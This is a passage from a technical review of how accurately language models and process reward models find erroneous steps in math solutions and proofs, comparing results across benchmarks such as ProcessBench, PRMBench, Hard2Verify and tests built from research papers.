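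A natural error was usually a plausible continuation for the model that wrote it, and the later steps tend to build on it. To find it, a verifier may have to redo a calculation or recognise that a theorem does not apply. A planted error may contradict text left over from the correct solution, so a verifier can sometimes find it by comparing two lines. But planting can also produce errors, such as circular arguments, that are rare in ordinary solutions and in a PRM's training data, and these could be harder to find than natural errors.

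The PRMBench category scores suggest another explanation for the change in ranking. The PRM and GPT-4o scored almost the same on false and contradictory statements (71.0 and 70.9) and on missing conditions and deceptive steps (75.5 and 75.8). GPT-4o led clearly only on redundant and circular steps, by 59.7 to 52.1. Its overall lead therefore comes from the category where the PRM's labelling convention differs most from the benchmark's.

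This still doesn't explain the PRM's lead of nearly 12 points on *ProcessBench*, since the two models were level on most of the planted errors. The lead could come from the origin of the errors or from the task, because models must find the first error in *ProcessBench* but judge every step in PRMBench. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on errors it wrote itself. To isolate the effect of planting errors, researchers would need to test the same verifiers on planted and natural errors of the same types, with the same task and convention.

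Some of the PRM800K solutions that GPT-4o altered for PRMBench came from the training set, so a PRM trained on PRM800K may have been trained on the original solutions, with their steps labeled correct. This might help it detect the changes, or make it more likely to rate the altered solutions as correct because most of the text is familiar.

### Scores since 2025

Published scores on PRMBench have risen since 2025. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reported 74.6 for a generative PRM with 14 billion parameters and 73.9 for a version with 4 billion. For each step, the PRM reads the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and the rest of the solution. Before giving a verdict, it writes out four checks: whether the step fits with earlier steps, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still serves the problem.

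The PRM still scores about 9 points below humans, and part of its improvement may come from familiarity with the data. The team used hard examples from PRM800K in the second stage of training, and any overlap with PRMBench could raise the score without making the PRM better at judging new solutions. But familiarity alone does not guarantee a high score, since the PRM that Zheng and colleagues had trained on PRM800K scored only 58.3 in the same comparison.

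On *ProcessBench* there is no similar rise. The table compares average F1 scores from several years.

| Verifier | Published | Average F1 on *ProcessBench* |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2024 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | 78.3 |
| FlexiVe, built on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | Listed in a 2026 survey | 86.3 |
| Four commercial models tested for *LeanPRM* | 2026 | 79.8–84.9 |
| GPRM-14B | 2026 | 75.8 |

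The FlexiVe figure is the mean of four scores listed in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of AI systems that work with some autonomy. FlexiVe's lowest score was 80.4, on Omni-MATH. GPRM-14B scores below the 72-billion-parameter PRM from 2025 but is only about a fifth of its size. The GPRM-14B paper does not include the larger model in its *ProcessBench* comparison.

Surprisingly, none of the later verifiers in the table beats o1-mini. The commercial models tested for *LeanPRM* include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are far better at mathematics than o1-mini and unlikely to be worse at noticing a wrong calculation. Differences in the prompt may have lowered their scores somewhat. They may also apply a stricter standard than the annotators and reject steps whose justification the annotators thought sufficient. Or they may find real errors that the annotators missed,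 which would be scored as mistakes.

The 12 points between o1-mini and a perfect score are therefore a poor measure of how much models could still improve. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, particularly on Olympiad-level problems. Researchers could estimate how many of the models' apparent mistakes are real by reading the solutions on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the label. Better labels would not make the test harder, though. It leaves out the solutions on which annotators could not agree, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a model judges the steps that people found hardest.

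### Logic, science and medicine

Verifiers do much worse on some problems outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) tests whether they can find the first error in logical and scientific reasoning. It calculates F1 from the same two accuracies as *ProcessBench*.

| Verifier | Mixed reasoning | Deductive reasoning | Inductive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 36.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6 | 35.2 | 61.1 |
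| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.0 | 48.3 | 76.0 |

The PRM's score is less than half of its 78.3 on *ProcessBench*, which means much of what it learned from mathematical solutions did not transfer. GPT-5.5 also did poorly on deduction, locating 25.7% of the errors and accepting only 56.0% of the error-free solutions, so mathematical training alone is unlikely to explain the PRM's low deductive score. The deductive problems may be harder for any verifier to check, or their labels may be less clear.

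*MedPRMBench* (2026) tests medical reasoning with the same scoring formula as PRMBench. GPT-5.4 scored highest among the prompted critics, at 75.4. Med-PRM-Reward, a PRM made for medical reasoning, flagged 83.8% of the wrong steps but scored only 56.1 because it also rejected many correct ones. The PRMs that accepted almost every step on PRMBench had the opposite problem. A doctor relying on Med-PRM-Reward would have to recheck many correct steps along with the wrong ones.

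## How well models find the wrong step in Olympiad and research proofs

Proof problems have no final answer to compare with a known one. Researchers therefore can't use the easiest way of collecting flawed solutions, which is to pick those with wrong answers, because an attempted proof ends with the statement it was meant to establish whether or not the argument works. Several PRMs seem to score a solution largely by the answer in its last step, but the last line of a proof gives no clue about whether the proof is correct. A verifier also has to check that each step is justified, because even a true statement leaves a gap in the proof if nothing supports it.

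Errors in the middle of a proof can be hard to see. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one wrong claim, every later step may follow from the one before it even though the proof as a whole is unsound.

### Results on Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues built *Hard2Verify* from 80 problems set in ten recent competitions. Shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) supplied 39 of the problems, and 12 came from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions without web search or a code interpreter. After filtering, the dataset has 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, of which 780 are wrong.

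The published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were flawless. All three models tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps.

The researchers tested 29 verifiers, of which 23 were prompted critics and 6 were PRMs. The table shows ten of them.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | Balanced F1 on the first-error task |
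|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 52.5 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 94.8% | 67.3% | 60.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 60.6 |
| o4-mini | 97.5% | 52.3% | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 39.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97.0% | 36.5% | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 2.5 |

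All ten verifiers accept most correct steps, so strong and weak verifiers differ almost entirely in how many wrong steps they flag. GPT-5, whose balanced accuracy was 86.5%, flagged 614 of the 780 wrong steps, while Llama-3.3-70B flagged 79. Weak verifiers fail by accepting nearly every step. An exception is Skywork-PRM-7B, which accepted only 51.6% of correct steps and flagged 25.5% of wrong ones, so it was more likely to flag a correct step than a wrong one.

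Some mistakes count several times in the table's detection rates. Flawed solutions have about five wrong steps each, partly because annotators rejected every step that derived from an error. A verifier that detects the first error can reject the steps that build on it without further checking, and one that misses it will probably accept them too. The first-error task avoids this by counting each flawed solution once.

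Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but only 37.3 here. Llama-3.3-70B fell further, from 58.0 to 2.5. The problems here are harder and mostly open-ended, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the convention demands more justification. The scores don't show which of these differences mattered most. The PRM's score is also less precise than the critics' because Pandit and colleagues apparently tested it on only half of the dataset. Its percentages fit a sample of 18 flawless solutions, of which it passed 10, and 82 flawed ones, of which it located the error in 23.

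To see where models and annotators disagree, the researchers read the output of Seed-OSS-36B, which they consider relatively strong for an open model. In one step of a solution to a problem from the IMO 2024 shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 considered numbers α other than even integers. It wrote α as a whole number m plus a fraction β, but treated only the case where m is odd and β is at least 2/3. For that case it used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which says that the fractional parts of the multiples of an irrational number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Annotators rejected the step because it ignored numbers such as 2.1, where m is even and β is below 1/3. They also objected that the solution did not specify which estimate it took from the theorem. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. A reader can follow the argument for the one case given and still miss this gap, because finding it requires working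 out which cases the proof needs.

### Asking for the first error or for every verdict

Pandit and colleagues tested all 23 critics on the first-error task in two ways. They asked each critic directly for the first wrong step, and they also derived it from the critic's verdicts on every step. The table converts their percentages for five critics into numbers of solutions.

| Verifier | Flawless solutions passed (of 42), asked directly | From step verdicts | First errors located (of 158), asked directly | From step verdicts |
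|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 36 | 99 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 34 | 83 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 | 38 | 63 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 | 41 | 48 | 32 |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that giving a verdict on every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps it identify errors if it is capable enough. The counts support this only weakly. GPT-5 located eight more errors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro located two fewer, and Gemini's large gain in score came entirely from raising fewer false alarms. Asking for every verdict mainly made critics more accepting, with 19 of the 23 passing more flawless solutions. That helps a critic that rejected too much but harms one that already missed most errors, like Seed-OSS-36B.

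Tyen and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when checking each step made models more likely to reject flawless solutions. They asked about each step separately, whereas the *Hard2Verify* critics gave all their verdicts in one response. Asking directly for the first wrong step may also suggest to the model that there is one, even though the prompt allows the answer "no error".

Locating an error remained harder than noticing that one existed. Judging step by step, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but correctly located the first error in only 107. It therefore chose the wrong step as the first error in more than a quarter of the flawed solutions it rejected.

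### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Pandit and colleagues ran three models on the every-step task at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Between low and high effort, balanced F1 rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5's score rose by about 12%, to 85.8.

They also tested whether many short attempts could replace one long one. For each solution, they collected 32 low-effort responses from gpt-oss-20B, drew between 4 and 16 at random, and took the majority verdict on each step. The score hardly changed with the number of responses. Their explanation is that steps have to be checked one after another, so more time to think about each step helps more than several rushed judgments.

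A more basic limit of voting is that it removes mistakes that vary between attempts but reinforces mistakes that a model makes most of the time. If a model flags a certain wrong step in 30% of its attempts, independently each time, a majority vote over nine attempts will flag that step only about 10% of the time. Voting helped QwQ-32B-Preview on *ProcessBench* because many of its mistakes were false alarms that appeared in only some attempts. On *Hard2Verify*, the typical mistake is to accept a wrong step, and if a model usually makes that mistake, the few attempts that catch it will usually be outvoted.

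Treating a step as wrong if any attempt flags it makes better use of those rare attempts. Under the same assumptions, nine attempts would catch the wrong step 96% of the time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* applies this rule to GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from 2026, which found about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify* after eight attempts. The rule also produces more false alarms, because each attempt can add new ones but can't remove those from other attempts.

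### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A verifier can reject a flawed proof without finding its flaw, as did four of the six students who rejected Weber and Alcock's analysis proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do this. Experts with doctoral-level training read 888 model-written proofs from start to finish. The problems came from undergraduate courses, doctoral exams and similar sources. The experts distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips in notation.

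Eleven models then judged whether each proof was valid and explained why. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the explanations with the experts' notes. Its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. The table covers four of the eleven models.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a matching explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
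| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. When explanations had to match, no model exceeded a balanced F1 of 65.1. Models would probably score higher on typical proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts.

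In the error analysis, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated conventional omissions or harmless notation as real errors. These objections are mistakes under a rule that allows recoverable errors, but the *Hard2Verify* annotators might have agreed with some of them. Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained either an incomplete argument or faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap.

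*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between noticing an error and locating it. Experts marked the first wrong step in proofs that GPT-4o had written for 350 Olympiad-style and 200 university problems. GPT-5.4 read each proof once. It correctly judged whether the proof was valid in 88.3% of the Olympiad-style cases, but it both judged validity and located any error correctly in only 72.3%. On the university proofs, it scored 87.0% and 75.0%. Its accuracy on the stricter measure ranged from 92.5% in abstract algebra to 50% in convex analysis, though the convex analysis figure is based on only 30 proofs. GPT-4o is much weaker at mathematics than the models that wrote the *Hard2Verify* solutions, so its errors are probably easier to find.

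### Checking one's own work

Developers often have a model check its own proofs, which works badly if the model tends to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Both models caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to find, rather than Gemini having a blind spot for its own mistakes.

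*TCS-BENCH* (2026) tests models on research problems in theoretical computer science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so repeating the check would seldom have revealed doubt. When a different model critiqued the proofs, a randomly chosen correct proof had a roughly 85% to 90% chance of being rated above a randomly chosen incorrect one. However, an automated verifier grades the benchmark's proofs, so some of this success may reflect agreement between models.

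### Whether checking is easier than solving

Supervision by a weaker judge works only if checking a solution is easier than writing one. For each of their three solvers, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model got right when solving a problem with the share on which its verdicts matched the annotators' when it checked the same solution. The second share was higher on nearly all problems. They conclude that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

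This comparison is an easy test of checking. A verifier that accepted every step without reading it would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its two shares would be equal. A higher share for checking shows only that the model did better than accepting everything. But Pandit and colleagues also report that the verifiers that flag the most errors are roughly the models that are best at solving hard problems. They suggest that checking may require a basic level of solving ability.

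Kong and colleagues compared models' ability to write proofs with their ability to check them on 31 doctoral-level problems, using the models' own proofs and 91 proofs for them to check. Models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). As a result, skill at writing proofs had little relation to overall checking performance (0.21). Claude Opus 4.8 is a clear exception to the first pattern. On the full set, it was the second-best of the eleven models at writing undergraduate proofs, but it rejected the smallest share of invalid ones.

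### Papers with errors their authors later corrected

Research papers are much longer than competition solutions and are not divided into numbered steps. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tests models on research papers whose authors had already found an error. Authors who replace a paper on a preprint server can add a comment on what changed, so the researchers searched papers posted between 2023 and 2025 for comments that mentioned fixing a lemma, theorem or proposition. They checked the results by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors, which they named ArxivMathGradingBench.

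In one comment, the author writes that the proof of Lemma 5 is incorrect because it omits one of the equations defining a surface, and that the paper's main result may not be true. In another, an author reports that a colleague noticed a mistake in the calculations for Lemma 4.1, which did not affect the main results.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini each paper as a PDF and had it list possible errors. They ran it eight times and combined the lists, then used another copy of the model to decide which entries matched the author's comment. The combined lists missed about 40% of the known errors and included several entries per paper that matched no known error.

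A model may list real errors that an author's comment leaves out, because the comment covers only the errors that the author found and chose to mention. Measured precision is therefore a lower bound. For example, if a model lists five faulty places and one matches the comment, its measured precision is 20%. If two of the other four are real errors that the author never noticed, its true precision is 60%.

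The share of errors found could be too high, because the researchers compared only locations. A model that lists Lemma 5 for a mistaken reason gets credit for finding the error there. The training data may also have included corrected versions of some papers. On the other hand, GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and the papers' own authors had missed these errors when they first posted their work.

### Attempts at research problems

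The same researchers built a second test, FirstProofGradingBench, in which a model must both locate an error and correctly explain why it is wrong. The test uses material from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that no leading AI system could solve at the time of release. In the second round, four AI systems produced 39 attempted proofs, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. The researchers excluded one system because its proofs had too many errors, and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed about whether major revisions were needed. This left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' reports into a list of 24 errors, each with a quotation from the proof and a description of the fault.

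One of these errors is in a proof about matroids, which are structures that generalise linear independence. The problem asks for an operation that reverses an ordering. The AI system asserted, without any calculation, that its operation did so. The step leaves out the central part of the argument, though it reads like a routine remark.

When GPT-5.5 read each whole proof at high reasoning effort, it found 54% of the errors the referees had identified, and 76% of its objections matched one of those errors. It could search the web, though not the First Proof site. Unlike in the other two tests, running it more times found almost no additional errors, so it seems to have missed the same ones every time. Splitting each proof into self-contained modules raised the share found to 66% in a single run.

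*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* treats the 76% as a direct measurement of precision because the referees reviewed the whole proof. That assumes the referees found every error, but journal editors told Greiffenhagen that referees rarely find plain mistakes, so some of GPT-5.5's objections that the referees didn't raise could be valid. The test is also so small that finding one more or one fewer error would change the 54% by about 4 points.

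*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) uses 21 AI-written proofs of problems from the first round of First Proof. Experts had judged 11 of them valid and 10 flawed. Sun built an agent that tries to write out every step in more detail. For each step, it lists the statements from the proof, the outside results and the routine background facts that the step needs. It marks a step as verified only if it has a proof or a precise source for every outside result, and as flawed only if it can state a specific error. It re-examines any flaw before rejecting a proof, and accepts a proof only if it has verified every step.

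The table gives averages over three trials. To get credit for a flawed proof, a method also had to identify a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole text | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Codex 5.4, whole text, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Strict step-level agent | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

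Sun emphasises that the agent caught all ten flawed proofs. But reading one sentence at a time gave the same number of correct verdicts overall, because the agent's elaborate record-keeping prevented one missed error and added one false rejection. Ten proofs are too few to show that the agent rarely misses errors, since a verifier that misses a fifth of flawed proofs would still catch all ten about 11% of the time.

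The three valid proofs that the agent rejected relied on unstated conventions. In one, specialists assume that a certain group is linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices, although the general definition does not guarantee this. The other two divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. Experts assume that these entries are positive, but the stated conditions allow them to be zero. The agent's objections were correct for the proofs as written. Weber's professors disagreed over a similar question, whether a student could rely on a theorem without mentioning it.

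Because First Proof is public, models may have been trained on discussions of these proofs. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed exposure to such material. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs when asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, and suspects that it had learned about the problems from the internet. Gemini may also be better at this task, or the wording of the request may have helped. Results on 21 published proofs can't distinguish between these explanations.

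### Results for newer models

The most recent evidence on research proofs concerns whole proofs rather than single steps. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of the worst flaw in each of 30 proofs from papers withdrawn from a machine-learning conference. Reviewers had pointed out a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described the other 13 as correct. Before rating a flaw, the model had to try to write out a repair. It gave a flawed proof a worse rating than a correct one with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This does not show how often the model found the flaw that the reviewers had pointed out.

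On whole *Hard2Verify* solutions, the commercial models that *LeanPRM* tested scored 4 to 9 points lower in balanced accuracy than GPT-5, an older model. Differences in the prompt may explain this gap, as they may on *ProcessBench*. The full set also has only 42 flawless solutions, so each one wrongly flagged lowers balanced accuracy by more than a point.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports results for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on easier problems. Given 200 *ProcessBench* solutions to grade-school and competition problems, the model located 85 of 100 errors exactly and passed 97 of 100 flawless solutions. Nine of its 15 misses were off by a single step, so some of them may come from unclear boundaries between steps. Unlike the verifiers in the original *ProcessBench* tests, the model was given the reference solution and the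 final answer. Even so, its F1 of about 91 is close to o1-mini's 2024 scores on the two full problem sets, which were 93.2 and 88.9.

The published figures on how well models locate errors in Olympiad, university and research proofs come from models no newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so they do not reflect what the strongest systems can do.

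## Judging a step with and without the rest of the argument

In most of the tests described so far, the verifier saw at least the problem and the earlier steps, and often the whole solution. The scores therefore do not directly measure how well someone can judge a step without seeing the whole argument, as a debate judge may have to.

### Three amounts of context

Line 6 of the fraction solution is "So x = −14". A reader who sees only this line cannot tell whether it is right, but one who also sees line 5, 5x = 6x − 14, can redo the subtraction and reject line 6 without the rest of the solution. A step's premises are the earlier statements it relies on, in this case line 5. Experiments therefore have to distinguish three conditions: the step's text alone, the step with its premises, and the step with the whole solution.

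*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* gives an example from a model-written solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution shows that a certain set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. The proof of a later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second.

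A verifier given only the later proof reads that the elements of S have the same sign because of an earlier result. It can check what follows from this claim, but not the claim itself, because it can't see the earlier result. If it accepts such references, it misses the error, but if it rejects them, it will also reject sound steps in any proof that builds on earlier results.

If the verifier can see the earlier result, it can compare the two statements, find the counterexample {1, −2} and reject the step. It doesn't need the definition of S or the proof of the earlier result. But this check only tests whether the step follows from the earlier result, so it would not reveal an error in that result.

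A verifier with the whole solution has all of this information and can also check whether another passage explains why the signs agree. But it has to notice the mismatch unprompted, by recalling the exact wording of a much earlier result while reading a plausible sentence.

The table shows whether a verifier has enough information to detect this fault and three others.

| Fault | Text alone | With premises | With whole solution |
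|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation written out in the step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier result used as if it were stronger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Valid deduction from a false premise | No | Only if the premise is visibly false | Yes |
| Missing case | No | Only at the step that combines the cases | Yes |

A perfect verifier would never lose anything by seeing more. A real one might, if irrelevant text distracts it.

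### Premises listed by the solver

Before a verifier can be shown only the premises of a step, someone has to identify them. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had the solver do this. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo a worked example of a format they call Natural Program. In this format, the model numbers the facts in the problem, then numbers each step of its solution and lists the facts and earlier steps it uses. A step might begin "#5 (by #1 #4)". To check this step, the researchers gave the same model only the text of #1, #4 and #5 and asked whether the reasoning was correct. A solution passed only if every step did.

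They tested this on six tasks, with 50 valid and 50 flawed solutions for each. Four of the tasks are math problems, one is about dates, and one requires joining the last letters of several words. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

| What GPT-3.5-turbo saw | Worked examples in the prompt | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 2 | 97% | 7% | 52% |
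| One step with all preceding text | 1 | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step with its premises | 0 | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| One step with its premises | 1 | 85% | 54% | 69% |

When the model read a whole solution at once, it accepted almost everything. The second and fourth rows test the effect of context most cleanly, because they differ only in how much earlier text the model saw. Removing the irrelevant text raised both the share of valid solutions the model accepted and the share of flawed ones it rejected. On grade-school problems, these rates rose from 64% and 56% to 84% each.

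The dates task distorts the averages. When the model saw only the premises instead of all preceding text, its acceptance of valid solutions to that task rose from 26% to 90%, but its rejection of flawed ones fell from 76% to 56%. Averaged over the other tasks, the same change raised acceptance from 73% to 83% and rejection from 42% to 54%, so the benefit is more even than it appears in the table. The worked example mattered at least as much as the choice of context, since the mean for premises alone was 53% without it and 69% with it.

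The method failed on the task of joining letters, where the model rejected only 6% of flawed solutions. Ling and colleagues suggest this is because each step depends on all the previous ones, which leaves nothing to remove.

Checking a step against only its listed premises also depends on the solver listing the right ones. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but left the March figure out of its premises. The verifier rejected the step because nothing it was given supported the number 0.81. Ling and colleagues count this as a success because the solver gave the wrong support for its step, but it is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether the calculation is right.

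In another problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies and receives more pennies from her parents. The question is how many pennies she now has. The solver took "pennies" to mean cents and converted the quarters, so it started her with 267. The verifier missed the mistake. The arithmetic is right if "pennies" means cents, and the one premise the solver cited does not show whether the word means cents or coins.

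### Premises found in an existing solution

Most written solutions don't come with numbered premises. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models find them afterwards. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step, but is no longer enough if any member is removed. In the fraction solution, line 7 gives the denominator as 3(−14) − 7. Its premises are line 2 (the denominator is 3x − 7) and line 6 (x is −14).

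A missing premise can make a sound step impossible to verify, while an unnecessary one does little harm, so the most important measure is recall, the share of the true premises that a model finds. Across four collections of school and competition problems, recall was 96% to 98% for Llama 3.1 70B and 90% to 94% for GPT-4o. If a model has an independent 95% chance of finding each premise, it will still miss at least one premise of a two-premise step about 10% of the time.

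Asking about each pair of steps separately took more computation and was usually less precise, because models often marked a step as a premise when the link was only indirect. The reference premises came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. When two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples, they disagreed with its premises in 4 and with its error labels in 5.

The researchers then used the premises to look for errors. A model checked each step's calculations from the step's text alone, and checked its logic against its premises. A program then followed the links between steps and marked a step as an inherited error if it passed both checks but relied on a wrong step. For comparison, the same model classified each step in a single request that included the problem and all preceding steps.

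The table gives the share of steps that two models classified correctly in flawed solutions to grade-school problems.

| Kind of step | GPT-4o, all preceding steps | GPT-4o, premises | Llama 3.1 70B, all preceding steps | Llama 3.1 70B, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Contains its own error | 48.2% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| Inherits an earlier error | 13.2% | 44.9% | 12.0% | 57.5% |

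The largest gains are on inherited errors, which the program identified by following links, without further judgment by the model. On steps with their own errors, GPT-4o gained only 7 percentage points. Even this gain may not come from the shorter context, because the premise method also split one broad question into narrower ones. The models may also have accepted fewer of the steps with inherited errors than their low scores suggest, because they got no credit for flagging such a step as an ordinary error.

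When models saw less of the argument, they were more likely to reject correct steps, especially if the models were small. On flawless solutions to competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 90.6% to 51.0%. Giving three of the larger models the reference premises instead of the ones they had found changed their average accuracy by less than 4 points on each collection. At this level of difficulty, errors came mainly from judging the steps rather than from finding their premises.

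### Rewriting a proof as self-contained modules

A step in a long proof may depend on a definition from several pages earlier, or on an assumption that holds only within one case. A list of earlier lines may not show these dependencies. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has a language model rewrite the whole proof as a set of modules. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion in ordinary mathematical language. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5.4 mini carried out the whole procedure.

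1. The model rewrites the solution as a theorem supported by propositions, which lemmas may support in turn.
2. In a separate call for each module, the model compares the module with the original solution. If it finds a change in meaning, it rewrites the proof, making at most three attempts in all.
3. In another call for each module, the model checks whether the module's proof establishes its conclusion. It sees the definitions and assumptions that apply there and the statements of any other modules that the proof uses, but not their proofs. It takes those statements as true but must confirm that their conditions hold.
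4. A final call, the calibration step, compares the reported errors with the original solution, decides which are genuine, and gives a verdict on each original step.

The researchers ran the procedure up to eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it.

The modules must not depend on one another in a circle. If one module proved A from B and another proved B from A, each could pass its check even though A and B had no real support. The format prevents this by letting each module use only results that do not depend on it.

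The format also limits how much the model has to read at once. Suppose each module's premises, conclusion and proof are at most L characters long and modules are nested at most D levels deep. A module can inherit assumptions from at most D others and, because naming a module takes at least one character, use the results of at most L others. The text needed for one check is then at most proportional to L(L + D + 1), however many modules the proof contains. Shorter inputs do not guarantee correct verdicts, but the researchers expect them to help because language models tend to do worse as their input grows.

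#### Gains over reading the whole proof

After eight runs on *Hard2Verify*, the module method found about as many of the wrong steps as a direct reading of the whole solution, but flagged 28% fewer correct steps per solution. Part of that reduction may come from the prompts. The calibration prompt told the model not to mark a step wrong for routine omissions, while the direct-reading prompt, taken from Pandit and colleagues, did not include this instruction.

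On the research proofs in FirstProofGradingBench, a single run with modules found 66% of the errors and direct reading found 54%, with almost the same precision. Further runs raised the module method's share to 71%.

The gap after a single run is only about three errors. GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched the referees' errors. The researchers reviewed eight of the matches it credited to the module method and disagreed with two. A few mistaken matches could therefore account for much of the gap, although such mistakes may have helped the direct reading too.

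The method is expensive. Eight runs on the 200 *Hard2Verify* solutions cost about $264, compared with $30 for direct reading.

#### Removing parts of the method

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time on *Hard2Verify*.

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| No check that the rewrite is faithful | Slightly worse than the full method, at about three quarters of the cost |
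| Rewrite shown to the model, but no separate module checks | Better than direct reading, worse than the full method |
| Module checks, but no calibration | Worse than direct reading |
| Each original step judged separately, with the whole solution in view | Higher precision but lower recall; needed six runs to match the recall of one direct reading |
| Each original step judged separately, with only the problem in view | Lower precision and recall than with the whole solution, for any number of runs |

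The last two rows are the most direct test of context, since both involve judging the same steps one at a time. Seeing the rest of the solution improved both precision and recall. But judging steps one at a time did not beat direct reading, even with about as many calls as the module method makes, so the full method's advantage must come partly from the rewriting.

The version without surrounding text is the closest available measure of how well a current model judges a step from its text alone, though it also saw the problem. After four runs, its precision and recall were 0.73 and 0.61, but the appendix does not specify which is which. If recall was 0.61, the model caught 61% of the wrong steps and accepted about 84% of the correct ones. If recall was 0.73, it caught 73% and accepted about 66%. Either way, its balanced accuracy would be roughly 70% to 72%, well above the 50% expected from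 guessing. Part of the shortfall comes from the labelling convention, because *Hard2Verify* counts steps built on an earlier error as wrong, and a verifier cannot recognise those without seeing the earlier step.

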